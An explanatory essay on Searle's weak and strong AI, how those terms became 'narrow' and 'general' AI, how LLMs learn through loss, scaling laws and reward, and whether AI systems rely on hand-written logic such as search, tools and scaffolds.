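# Weak AI, strong AI, and what error reduction in narrow systems says about general intelligence and risk

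## What do "weak AI" and "strong AI" mean?

"Weak AI" and "strong AI" are terms from the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher John Searle introduced them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) as names for two views of how computer programs relate to minds. Outside philosophy, most writers now use "weak AI" for a program that does one job, such as playing chess or recognising faces, and "strong AI" for a machine, so far hypothetical, whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Both meanings are in use, sometimes on the same web page, and people arguing about whether today's AI is really intelligent, or could become dangerous, often start with one meaning and end with the other.

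### Searle's definitions

Searle distinguished two views of the significance of computer simulations of human abilities. Weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, is the view that computers are chiefly a powerful tool for studying the mind. A psychologist who writes a theory as a program has to state it exactly, and can then run the program to test it. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" that literally understands things and has other cognitive states. On this view, because the program has such states, it is itself the explanation of how people think, not just a way to test explanations. Searle accepted weak AI, at least for the purposes of his paper, and attacked strong AI with the Chinese Room thought experiment.

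In Searle's usage, weak AI is a view about method in the study of the mind, and strong AI is a thesis about programs. Neither term names a kind of machine, so a spam filter, which nobody uses to study the mind, doesn't count as weak AI. Searle counted the brain as a machine and allowed that another machine with the brain's causal powers could think, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough by itself. On his terms, even a robot that everyone agreed was conscious would not settle the matter in favour of strong AI, because somebody would still have to show that the robot owed its mind to its program and not to what it was made from.

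Searle's main target was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who had written a small program that answered questions about short stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, even though that isn't in the text, because Schank's group had supplied it with the sort of information people have about restaurants. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI held that the machine literally understood the story, and that the program explained how people understand stories too.

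The program at the centre of the original argument was very narrow, but the argument did not rely on its narrowness. Searle wrote that his reasoning did not depend on the details of Schank's work and would apply to any program. It also did not depend on how well the program performed, since he imagined answers as good as a native speaker's. He granted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood English well, French less well and German even less. But he wrote that the computer's understanding was zero, exactly like that of his car and his adding machine.

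Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reworded the distinction in their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In an edition from the early 2000s, the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* defines the "weak AI hypothesis" as the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the "strong AI hypothesis" as the claim that machines that do so are actually thinking, not just simulating thought. Russell and Norvig add that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and don't care about the strong one, as long as their programs work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry makes much the same distinction.

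This rewording turns weak AI from a view about research tools into a claim about what machines can do, with no upper limit on their ability. A machine that did every kind of intellectual work as well as the best human specialists would fully confirm the weak AI hypothesis but leave the strong one open. The handbook chapter *Philosophy of AI* gives a harsher definition, in which weak AI means that AI merely simulates mental states. The word "merely" denies that AI has real mental states, which Searle's definition does not do. Under his definition, a psychologist can treat computers as useful tools and keep an open mind about whether any of them thinks.

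### How "strong" came to mean "general"

Some AI researchers used the terms to sort projects by ambition. Nils Nilsson used "weak AI" for work that provides aids to human thought and "strong AI" for work that tries to mechanise human-level intelligence. This is close to Searle's contrast between a tool and a mind, but "human-level" is a standard of ability, which a machine could meet whether or not it had a mind.

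The futurist Ray Kurzweil later used the terms differently in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Proulx (2007), who summarised a journal article about the book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Kurzweil contrasted "strong AI" with "narrow AI" rather than "weak AI", and meant by strong AI any AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. This definition leaves out the question of whether the machine understands anything.

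Goertzel disliked this usage, and in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* he gives two reasons. The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and it seemed needlessly insulting to call existing systems weak when one of them was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense. (Goertzel's paraphrase of that sense is slightly inaccurate. He describes it as the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should be presumed to have one, whereas Searle's version concerns what running the right program would give a machine.) He preferred "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Proulx reports that he also decided against "human-level AI" because the human level is hard to define and human minds might not be the smartest possible.

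AGI also has no single definition. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), an IBM guide last updated in July 2026, covers eight families of definition. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires flexible, resourceful intelligence about as reliable as a human's. A system could meet one of these definitions and fail the other, so a claim that AGI is near or impossible means little unless we know which definition the speaker is using.

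Popular guides merge the older distinction between weak and strong AI with the newer one between narrow AI and AGI. Built In's *Strong AI vs. Weak AI* describes today's technology as "narrow AI, previously called weak AI" and treats strong AI as another name for AGI. IBM does the same in a different guide from Bergmann and Downie's, and classes ChatGPT as narrow on the grounds that text-based chat is a single task. Northwood Tech, an American college, classes ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as weak AI. The Open University's free course *Machines, minds and computers* repeats Searle's definition of strong AI word for word, but adds a few lines later that weak AI systems are likely to be "quite narrow" in what they can do, which is not part of Searle's account.

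Scholars also use "strong" AI interchangeably with "general" AI, and "weak" with "narrow". Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) do so in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, even though they credit Searle with the distinction. They conclude that all existing systems are weak, including LLMs (the language models behind chatbots), because each is specific to a domain.

Other writers have objected. Antonio Lieto, in his book *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* (2021), warns against confusing the weak AI hypothesis with the distinction between narrow and general AI. In his view, researchers who build models of the mind are doing weak AI in the philosophical sense, however closely their programs follow human psychology, because they can use a model to understand a mental phenomenon without claiming that the model is the phenomenon. Aalto University's course page *Defining Artificial Intelligence*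 lists explaining how the two distinctions differ as a learning objective. Bergmann and Downie say that AGI and strong AI are not synonyms, and that people confuse them because they usually take consciousness to be either a precondition of general intelligence or a result of it.

That diagnosis seems right. Broad ability and consciousness may go together, but that is an empirical claim that needs an argument, and using one word for both makes it true by definition.

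### Some terms for the machinery

Most current AI systems have a *model* at their core. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, describe a model as a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as "80% cat, 20% dog". Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that determine what the function does. *Training* sets those numbers. They start out random, and each error on an example gives some information about which way to adjust them.

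A *large language model* (LLM) is a model with billions of parameters that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. They usually then train it further, for instance on people's judgements of which answers are better. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a way to run code. It chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems with each other or with people. For example, Marcus has proposed a benchmark for AGI made up of five tasks, all of which a single system would have to pass. The tasks include cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code.

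### Three questions about a system

Together, the two sets of terms concern whether a system has a mind, how many tasks it can do, and how well it does them.

Searle's strong AI concerns whether a system has a mind, which may be more than one question. Searle wrote about understanding, in the sense of words and thoughts being about things, while many later writers wrote about consciousness instead. A theory could imply that a machine has one without the other. Test scores cannot show whether a machine has a mind unless one first accepts a theory that connects behaviour with minds, and the dispute is about whether to accept such a theory.

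A system's breadth is the number of tasks it can do. A *narrow system* handles one task or a small family of them. A *general system* handles many unrelated tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. Generality in this sense has degrees, and it depends on how one counts tasks. IBM's guide treats chat as one task, though people use chat to get translations, computer code and help with their tax returns.

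Bergmann and Downie describe a disagreement over whether AGI requires a certain level of performance as well as breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig have argued that advanced LLMs already count as AGI because generality is the key element and these models can discuss and do many different things. Researchers at Google DeepMind reply that a system must also perform at a certain level, so a model that writes unreliable code does not yet qualify as AGI.

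Four examples show how far apart the answers can come.

| System | Does it have a mind? | How many tasks can it do? | How well does it do them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No, on almost any view | One small family: arithmetic | Faster and more accurately than any person |
| Go program, such as AlphaGo | Hardly anyone thinks so | One: the board game Go | Better than the best human players |
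| LLM agent | Disputed | Many, such as writing, programming, web research and operating a computer | Unevenly: often well, with errors that can turn up in any single case |
| Imagined conscious system with one skill | Yes, by stipulation | One: say, sorting buttons by colour | As well or as badly as one cares to imagine |

The popular definitions of weak and strong AI can conflict with Searle's. If the button-sorter were conscious because of its program, strong AI in Searle's sense would be true. Built In's guide would still classify it as weak AI, because it can only sort buttons. Conversely, the popular guides would call a machine strong AI if it could do any office job, even if it were not conscious. Such a machine would not contradict what Searle wrote in 1980.

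Someone who calls the LLM agent "weak" could mean that it has no mind, that it has few abilities, or that it is bad at what it does. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### The mimicry claim

With these questions apart, it is possible to set out a common argument about present-day AI, which can go by the name of the mimicry claim. Its topic came up, for instance, when the blogger Scott Alexander and his readers argued in 2021 over whether progress in narrow systems leads anywhere. Written out in full, it has five steps:

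1. Current systems learn by reducing error. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs come closer to the examples, and there is no more to the learning than that.
2. Doing this only imitates intelligence.
3. Where the statistics run out, logic that programmers wrote by hand does the rest.
4. So the success of narrow systems tells us nothing about general intelligence.
5. So it tells us nothing about the risk from general systems either.

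Serious writers hold parts of this chain of reasoning, though few people publish all of it. Segessenmann and Stadelmann define AI as the "simulation of behaviour usually associated with human intelligence" and say that LLMs get their power from interpolating (filling in the gaps) between examples in a vast body of training data. Bory and colleagues point out that chess software beats every active human player through statistical calculations that differ profoundly from the way people play, so its victories do not make it any more human. They also put "urgent" in quotation marks when they mention existential risk from strong AI, and they want more of the public debate to be about existing systems.

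Much of the argument's appeal comes from the comparison with a calculator. A calculator beats everyone alive at arithmetic, but, as Segessenmann and Stadelmann remark, no one would call it intelligent. Nor did anyone take long division by machine as a sign that machines would soon write novels or run companies. If a Go program is a calculator for Go and an LLM is a calculator for sentences, then it seems just as reasonable not to treat them as signs of general AI, and anyone who worries about general AI because of them has misunderstood what kind of thing they are.

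The five steps are different kinds of claims. Some are about engineering, such as the claims that systems learn by reducing error and that hand-written logic compensates when learning fails. We can check these by looking at how people build the systems. The step about imitation is less clear. It might mean that the systems have no minds, which is Searle's question. Or it might mean that they have learned a skill only superficially and will fail on cases unlike their examples, which is a question about performance that experiments can test.

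The last two steps, which each begin with "so", are inferences. Someone could accept the description of the machinery in steps one to three and still dispute that it implies anything about breadth or danger. They could also drop the step about programmed logic, on learning that a particular system contains very little of it, and keep the rest of the argument almost unchanged.

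## How does a system learn by reducing its errors?

The mimicry claim starts from the idea that training only moves a model's outputs closer to a set of examples. This is close to correct for the first and largest stage of training an LLM, but it leaves out later stages, where there is often no example to move towards. People also tend to mistake this description of training for a description of what a model does in use.

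### One step of training

Developers begin with a huge collection of text, cut into tokens. At each position, the model takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. *Large Language Models*, a January 2026 draft of a textbook chapter, points out that nobody has to label this data, because the text already contains the next token.

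The training program then measures the error. For LLMs, the usual measure, or loss, is cross-entropy, which for a single prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

The program next computes the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all of these numbers in one pass, working backwards from the loss through the network. The program then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which is why the method is called gradient descent. It repeats these steps on new batches of text, now often until it has gone through trillions of tokens.

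For example, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first is correct. The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient on each token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. A step of size 1, taken directly on the scores, subtracts the gradient from them.

| Token | Probability before | Gradient on the score | Change in the score | Probability after |
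|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 0.20 | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0.46 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.23 |

The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.78. A second step of the same kind would raise the probability of the correct token to about 0.66 and lower the loss to 0.42. The corrections get smaller as that probability approaches 1, because there is less error left to correct.

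In real training, the program cannot adjust the scores directly, because they are outputs. It can only adjust the parameters used to compute them, which the model also uses for other predictions. For instance, a model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and uses that list wherever the token appears. A correction that makes "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is" will therefore also shift predictions for sentences about Italy, French cooking and, very slightly, tax law, improving some and worsening others. Over many batches, the changes that last are mostly those that help across many sentences at once. In a table of stored answers, by contrast, correcting one entry would leave the rest unchanged.

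In this stage of training, the "correct" token is the one that came next in the text, whether or not the text was true. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes this stage as fitting the distribution of the text, and identifies imbalances in how often facts appear there as a primary source of false statements by models. Low loss is a sign of good prediction, and a good predictor of human writing will reproduce common human mistakes.

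### Why the loss cannot fall to zero

Text is only partly predictable. If half the sentences that begin "The coin came up" continue with "heads" and half with "tails", the best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.69. More training can lower that loss only by making the model memorise particular sentences, which doesn't help with new ones. The average loss of a perfect predictor is called the entropy of the text, and no model can have a lower average loss on new text.

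Suppose that the tokens in the three-token example follow 20%, 50% and 30% of the time across all the places where this context occurs. Then the model's predictions were already as good as possible, with an average loss of 1.03. The step that improved its prediction for one sentence would raise the average loss to 1.18. This is one reason developers take small steps and average the loss over many examples.

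Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a number on the floor for ordinary text. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, which they described as "the entropy of natural text". The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for its limited training data. They estimated E at 1.69, with exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. Such formulas are called scaling laws.

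The purpose of the exercise was to decide how to use a fixed amount of computing power. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that model size should grow much faster than data. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used as much computing power as that of Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and it predicted text better on every part of a standard test collection.

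Later work has kept this advice and revised much of the rest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their floor was 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed, and the published exponents were rounded too coarsely. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20, while the new fit gives about 20. The new fit also puts Chinchilla closer to perfect prediction. Using its size and data in the unrounded formulas, the gap above the floor is about 0.16 on the new fit, compared with 0.23 on the old one.

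Hoffmann and colleagues also used a simpler method, which fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal computing power. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found systematic biases in this method. The advice to increase model size and data together has held up better, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025).

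Forecasts far beyond the data are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts worse as the gap in computing power grows between the runs used for fitting and the run being predicted. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four real sets of training runs and looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in each set. At that scale, the curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

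A fitted E also may not be exactly the entropy of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also defines the floor as a property of the data source, but finds a higher one for diffusion models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. A property of the text shouldn't depend on the kind of model, so it is safer to treat E as the level that one family of models seems to be approaching.

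Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so the floor on prediction error does not imply that a model trained on human writing can at best approach the human level. A chemist who writes up an experiment has seen the result and only has to record it. A model predicting the result in that report has only the description of the set-up, and would need to know some chemistry to predict it well. The floor limits how well any system can predict text, but it does not measure how intelligent the writers were.

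### Learning from reward

In the training described so far, the correct token comes from text that somebody has already written. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such text. The model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. As before, the program computes a gradient and makes small changes to the parameters.

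AlphaGo, the best-known example, improved by playing Go against itself, with the rules of the game deciding who had won. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, it chose a move (move 37) that a professional would almost never have played. The move was very effective, and professionals later took it up. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses these cases to argue that a learning system can do more than return some average of what people have done. He adds that the approach works best where a program can check answers against explicit criteria, and less well where people disagree about what a good answer is.

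For LLMs, the clearest example of learning by reducing errors is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers use it for mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right or whether code runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a common algorithm in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and a checker gives each one +1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward with the average. If one answer in four is right, the average is −0.5. The right answer is 1.5 above the average, so it becomes more likely, and each wrong answer is 0.5 below, so it becomes less likely. If all four are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

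Reward can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. A model with random parameters would produce gibberish, and almost none of it would solve an equation. Imitation gives an LLM its starting point, and reinforcement learning can then lead it to behave differently from what it imitated.

### How recent models combine the two

Training methods differ between companies, and van Duijn and colleagues note that commercial developers often leave out of their reports the details needed to reproduce the work. But the usual sequence is public. Van Duijn and colleagues describe pretraining on a huge body of text, followed by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates a smaller set of good answers to instructions. Fine-tuning still uses cross-entropy. Developers now take some of these example answers, including worked reasoning, from larger models rather than people.

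Training on preferences comes next. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and that model's scores serve as the reward. This method mixes imitation and reward, because the model being trained can write answers that nobody has written before, but its score comes from an imitation of human judgement. Verifiable rewards move further from imitation, because a correct proof earns its reward even if a mathematician would find it strange.

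Fine-tuning and RLHF change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the view that these later stages only add a thin layer of polite behavior over the real model. Still, one of his examples shows that their effects can be partly separated from that knowledge and those skills. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, refused to answer many political questions. Independent groups altered the parameters so that it answered them, and reported that its scores on other tests largely stayed the same.

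The first step of the mimicry claim therefore needs correcting. Current LLMs do learn by reducing a measured error or raising a measured reward, which is the same kind of arithmetic with the sign reversed. But not all of this training brings their outputs closer to examples. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of a given model's ability comes from each stage of training, because companies publish so little about it.

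### What happens when people use the model

In ordinary use, a model's parameters stay fixed. A user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. There is no correct token to compare with, so there is no loss to compute and no gradient to follow. Error suppression happens during training, not while the deployed model runs.

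A fixed model can still give different answers to the same question, because the program that picks the tokens usually picks at random, in proportion to their probabilities. *Large Language Models* gives an example with four candidate tokens, the most likely of which has a probability of about 0.44. A setting called temperature changes how strongly the program favours the most likely token. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises that token's probability to 0.95 without changing the model. Lin attributes much of the blandness of chatbots to such settings and to fine-tuning that favours safe phrasing. He considers it mostly a product choice rather than a result of learning by prediction.

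A model can also seem to learn during a conversation. If the user includes a few solved examples, the model will often solve a new problem in the same way, an effect called in-context learning. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, this doesn't change the model's parameters. The examples are part of the input, and the effect ends when they are no longer there. Products that keep information about a user from one week to the next normally store notes and put them back into the input. A company may save conversations and train a later model on them, but that is a new round of training.

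An agent that runs its own code, gets an error message and tries again is correcting a mistake in the everyday sense. It can do this without changing its parameters because the error message becomes part of its input.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

People who dismiss LLMs often say that these models only predict the next token. Lin, whose article is a conceptual argument rather than an experiment, accepts this as a description of the mechanism. Pretraining rewards next-token prediction, and each run of the finished model produces probabilities for the next token, even when the model is part of a complex agent.

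Lin thinks it is a mistake to treat next-token prediction as a complete account of what systems built on language models can do. That account leaves out later training, which changes what the model predicts, and the software around the model. If a program treats some tokens as commands, such as a database search, and feeds the results back to the model, then predicting the next token becomes a way of choosing the next action. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected an older language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

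The databases supplied the knowledge, and Lin himself says that the predictor was unchanged. The example still shows that we can't infer the abilities of a whole system from how its model was trained. It shows much less about what the model itself has learned, and Lin holds that current LLMs lack human-like understanding.

The word "just" also carries an assumption about what prediction involves, and *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to question it. The paper proves that if a test can tell a model's output from real text, perhaps because the model's stories contradict themselves after a page, the test also provides a way to lower the model's next-token loss. A model with low enough loss would therefore pass the test. Predicting one token at a time does not, by itself, limit a model to patterns a few words long. The theorem is about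 matching the training text, though, and does not show how well a model handles problems unlike anything in it.

The theorem also doesn't specify how a model achieves the match, and neither does the loss. For example, a model might give "85" a high probability in the line "37 + 48 = 85" because it has stored this sum, or because its parameters carry out a procedure for adding. If the probability is the same, the loss on that line is the same, so it doesn't favour either method. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same reward for sound reasoning as for a shortcut that happens to produce the right answer.

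Training rewards a network for its outputs, so we can't infer what the network learned to compute from the fact that it was only trained to predict the next word. To find out whether a model has memorized sums or learned to add, someone has to examine its internal workings or test it on sums it cannot have seen.

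## Do current systems fall back on programmed logic?

The third step of the mimicry claim is that hand-written logic takes over where a system's statistical methods fail. Every AI product contains plenty of hand-written code, but most of it does the same thing whatever the user asks, and very little of it is a fallback for hard questions.

### Which parts people write

In a chatbot or an agent, the main learned part is the set of parameters. People write almost everything around it, including the *scaffold*, the program that supplies a model with its tools, memory and instructions. (Test organisers often call it a harness.)

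| Part | Hand-written or learned? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Hand-written | Computes the loss or reward and adjusts the parameters, before anyone uses the model |
| Code that runs the network | Hand-written | Combines the input with the parameters in a fixed order |
| Parameters | Learned | Determine which tokens get high probabilities |
| Sampling program | Hand-written | Picks a token; some versions exclude tokens that would break a required format |
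| Scaffold | Hand-written | Puts together the model's input and passes text between the model and its tools |
| Filters | Either | Block some requests and answers |
| Tools | Mostly hand-written | Run code, search the web, check proofs |

The complete code for running an LLM with billions of parameters can fit in about a thousand lines, none of which is specific to French verbs, chess or tax law. The model's abilities in those subjects depend on its parameters.

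Scaffolds often include instructions that a person wrote in ordinary English, such as "use the calculator for sums". These instructions become part of the model's input rather than rules that a program carries out, and the model's parameters determine what effect they have.

Hand-written rules can also shape a model's parameters without being part of the finished product. Marcus (2025) suggests in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that most developers now run systems of symbolic rules and train their models on the outputs. He adds that companies reveal little about this, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek has acknowledged doing it.

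### What happens with an unfamiliar question

If a user invents a card game, explains the rules in a paragraph and asks an LLM which card to play, the software splits the paragraph into tokens, as it can with any text. The network then does the same kind of arithmetic as it would for a question about the capital of France. No code checks whether the game appeared in the training data, and there is no programmed card-game logic to fall back on if it didn't. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the system always outputs some token, though the resulting advice may be good or bad.

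A conventional program will often stop with an error message in a case its programmers didn't foresee. An LLM's failures tend to look like answers, partly because the model will output "I don't know" only if training has made those tokens likely in that kind of situation.

Some chatbot products show a fixed message when a filter blocks a request. This is the nearest thing a chatbot has to a programmed fallback, but the message replaces the model's answer and doesn't help the model produce one.

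### Rules, search and learning

Some older AI systems fit the description of programmed logic well. An expert system consists of rules that programmers write after talking to specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, had several hundred rules, each roughly of the form "if a patient's test results show certain features, then a certain bacterium is a likely cause." The program could not give an answer for a case that no rule covered.

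The chess computer Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge and combined it with an enormous search. Its 480 special chips examined about 200 million positions per second on average. For each position at the end of a line of play, an evaluation function computed a score from about 8,000 features, such as a rook on the seventh rank. People had tuned most of these features by hand. The team had increased the number of features from about 6,400 after studying Deep Blue's earlier games against Kasparov and practice games against other grandmasters.

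This kind of progress depended on somebody noticing a gap. The hardware of Deep Thought 2, a predecessor of Deep Blue, couldn't recognise bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw more likely, so its builders added a software patch that slowed the whole system. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero, describes such programs as tuned so closely to chess that adapting them to other problems takes significant human effort.

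AlphaGo Zero kept the programmed search but replaced the hand-tuned evaluation with a learned network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the network takes in a Go position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. From the current position, the search follows a line of play, preferring moves that have turned out well so far or that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network once and uses the estimate of who will win to update the average estimate for each move that led there. During training, it did this 1,600 times per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then favoured the moves it had tried most often when choosing what to play.

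Silver and colleagues also measured what the search contributed. They ran a tournament in which one player was the bare network, which simply played its most probable move. Its Elo rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full system, which had five seconds of search per move. On the Elo scale, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the difference in ratings. A difference of 200 points gives the stronger player about three wins in four. For the 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero and its own network, the formula gives the network about one win in 211,000 games. Nobody played that many games, so this is an extrapolation, but the search clearly made a huge difference.

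Even without search, the network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 with search running on 176 graphics processors. By the same formula, the network alone would score about 37% against it.

The 2,130 points depended on the trained parameters as well as on programmed logic. The search contained the rules of Go but no strategy, and with random parameters at the start of training, the system played at random. After 40 days and 29 million games, the parameters had improved enough to make it the strongest Go program in the tournament. The bare network's strength also came partly from the search, because training adjusted the network to match the moves the search selected. The search ran on every move, however familiar the position, so it was not a fallback.

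### Whose logic is it when a model runs code?

LLM agents come closer to the third step of the mimicry claim, because they often use a conventional program for work that networks do unreliably. Take this problem: a factory packs 48,617 boxes of 253 screws each and then loses 19 boxes. How many screws are left? An agent might solve it like this:

1. The scaffold gives the model the question, along with a note that it can run Python code by writing it between two markers.
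2. The model produces tokens one at a time, as usual. Because of its training, the likely tokens here form a short program: `print((48617 - 19) * 253)`.
3. The scaffold detects the markers and sends the code between them to a Python interpreter, a program that executes Python.
4. The interpreter does the arithmetic and returns 12295294.
5. The scaffold adds this number to the text and runs the model again. The model now writes that 12,295,294 screws are left.

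The multiplication is programmed logic. People designed the interpreter and the processor it runs on, which will multiply correctly whether or not these numbers have ever appeared together in a text. But the agent's developers wrote no rule about lost boxes. The model's parameters produced both the decision to use Python and the translation of the story into an expression. If the model had written `48617 * 253 - 19`, which subtracts 19 screws instead of 19 boxes, the interpreter would have returned 12300082 without reporting an error.

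If "falling back on programmed logic" means using a calculator, agents do it routinely, as do human accountants. For the mimicry claim to hold, programmers must have foreseen the hard cases and written down how to solve them. An interpreter doesn't meet that condition, because it will run any valid program, including one nobody has written before.

Proof checkers are another kind of tool. In the language Lean, for example, people or models can write mathematical proofs precisely enough for a small fixed program, called the kernel, to check every step. A model can propose many wrong proofs in a row without harm, because the kernel will reject them. However, the kernel doesn't come up with the proof, and it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant to ask.

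Hand-written logic does more of the reasoning in AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that, according to Scientific American, can reliably solve geometry problems from mathematics olympiads. A deduction program works out everything that follows from a diagram. If this doesn't produce the proof, a language model suggests a point to add to the diagram, and the deduction starts again. The system therefore falls back on the learned network when the logic fails, which is the reverse of the mimicry claim.

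### Marcus's case for symbolic parts

Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which are programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra or ordinary computer code. He calls this combination *neurosymbolic*. He thinks networks learn well but generalise badly, while symbolic systems do the reverse. A symbolic rule such as *y* = 3*x* + 2 works for every number *x*, including numbers that nobody has tried.

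He argued in a 2025 essay that the leading companies have adopted this view without admitting it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had mocked the idea of "putting programs inside" them. But in 2023 OpenAI connected its models to a Python interpreter, and its later model o3 could also use one.

Marcus gives several examples of how much running code helps. Researchers at Apple asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, without writing code. The models failed at eight rings, which take at least 255 moves. Another group reported much better results when models such as o3 could write a program to solve it. Marcus also describes a crossword grid in which one of the down words was "RCRCT". It came from a version of ChatGPT that apparently wasn't running code. With code, o3 quickly built a valid grid.

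Marcus's main evidence is the performance of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. According to Scientific American, its reported scores were 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. Marcus takes these results to show that making models larger was bringing diminishing returns, while adding symbolic tools improved performance dramatically.

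In 2026 Marcus extended the argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after its source code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, where a condition determines what the program does next. He describes this as classical symbolic AI and concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He also welcomed a planning experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues, in which a hybrid system beat purely learned models and used nearly a hundred times less energy. But he notes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the system was built for one purpose and that the approach is "not a panacea".

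The evidence that tools help is convincing, but it is less clear that they explain most of the recent progress. Grok 4's tools included web search as well as code execution, so some of the 13-point gain may have come from looking things up.

The argument from Claude Code is weaker, because counting branch points doesn't show what the branches do. Programs that handle files, permissions and error messages have many branches. Finding out how much the scaffold contributes would require running the same model with and without it, as Silver and colleagues did with AlphaGo Zero's search, but Marcus offers no such comparison.

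Some evidence also suggests that the model mattered a great deal. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the software site martinfowler.com, dates a turning point in AI-assisted programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Claude Code had already been available for months. The article credits the new model "coupled with the Claude Code harness", which seems fairer than crediting either one alone. Its account is based on a programmer's impression, not an experiment.

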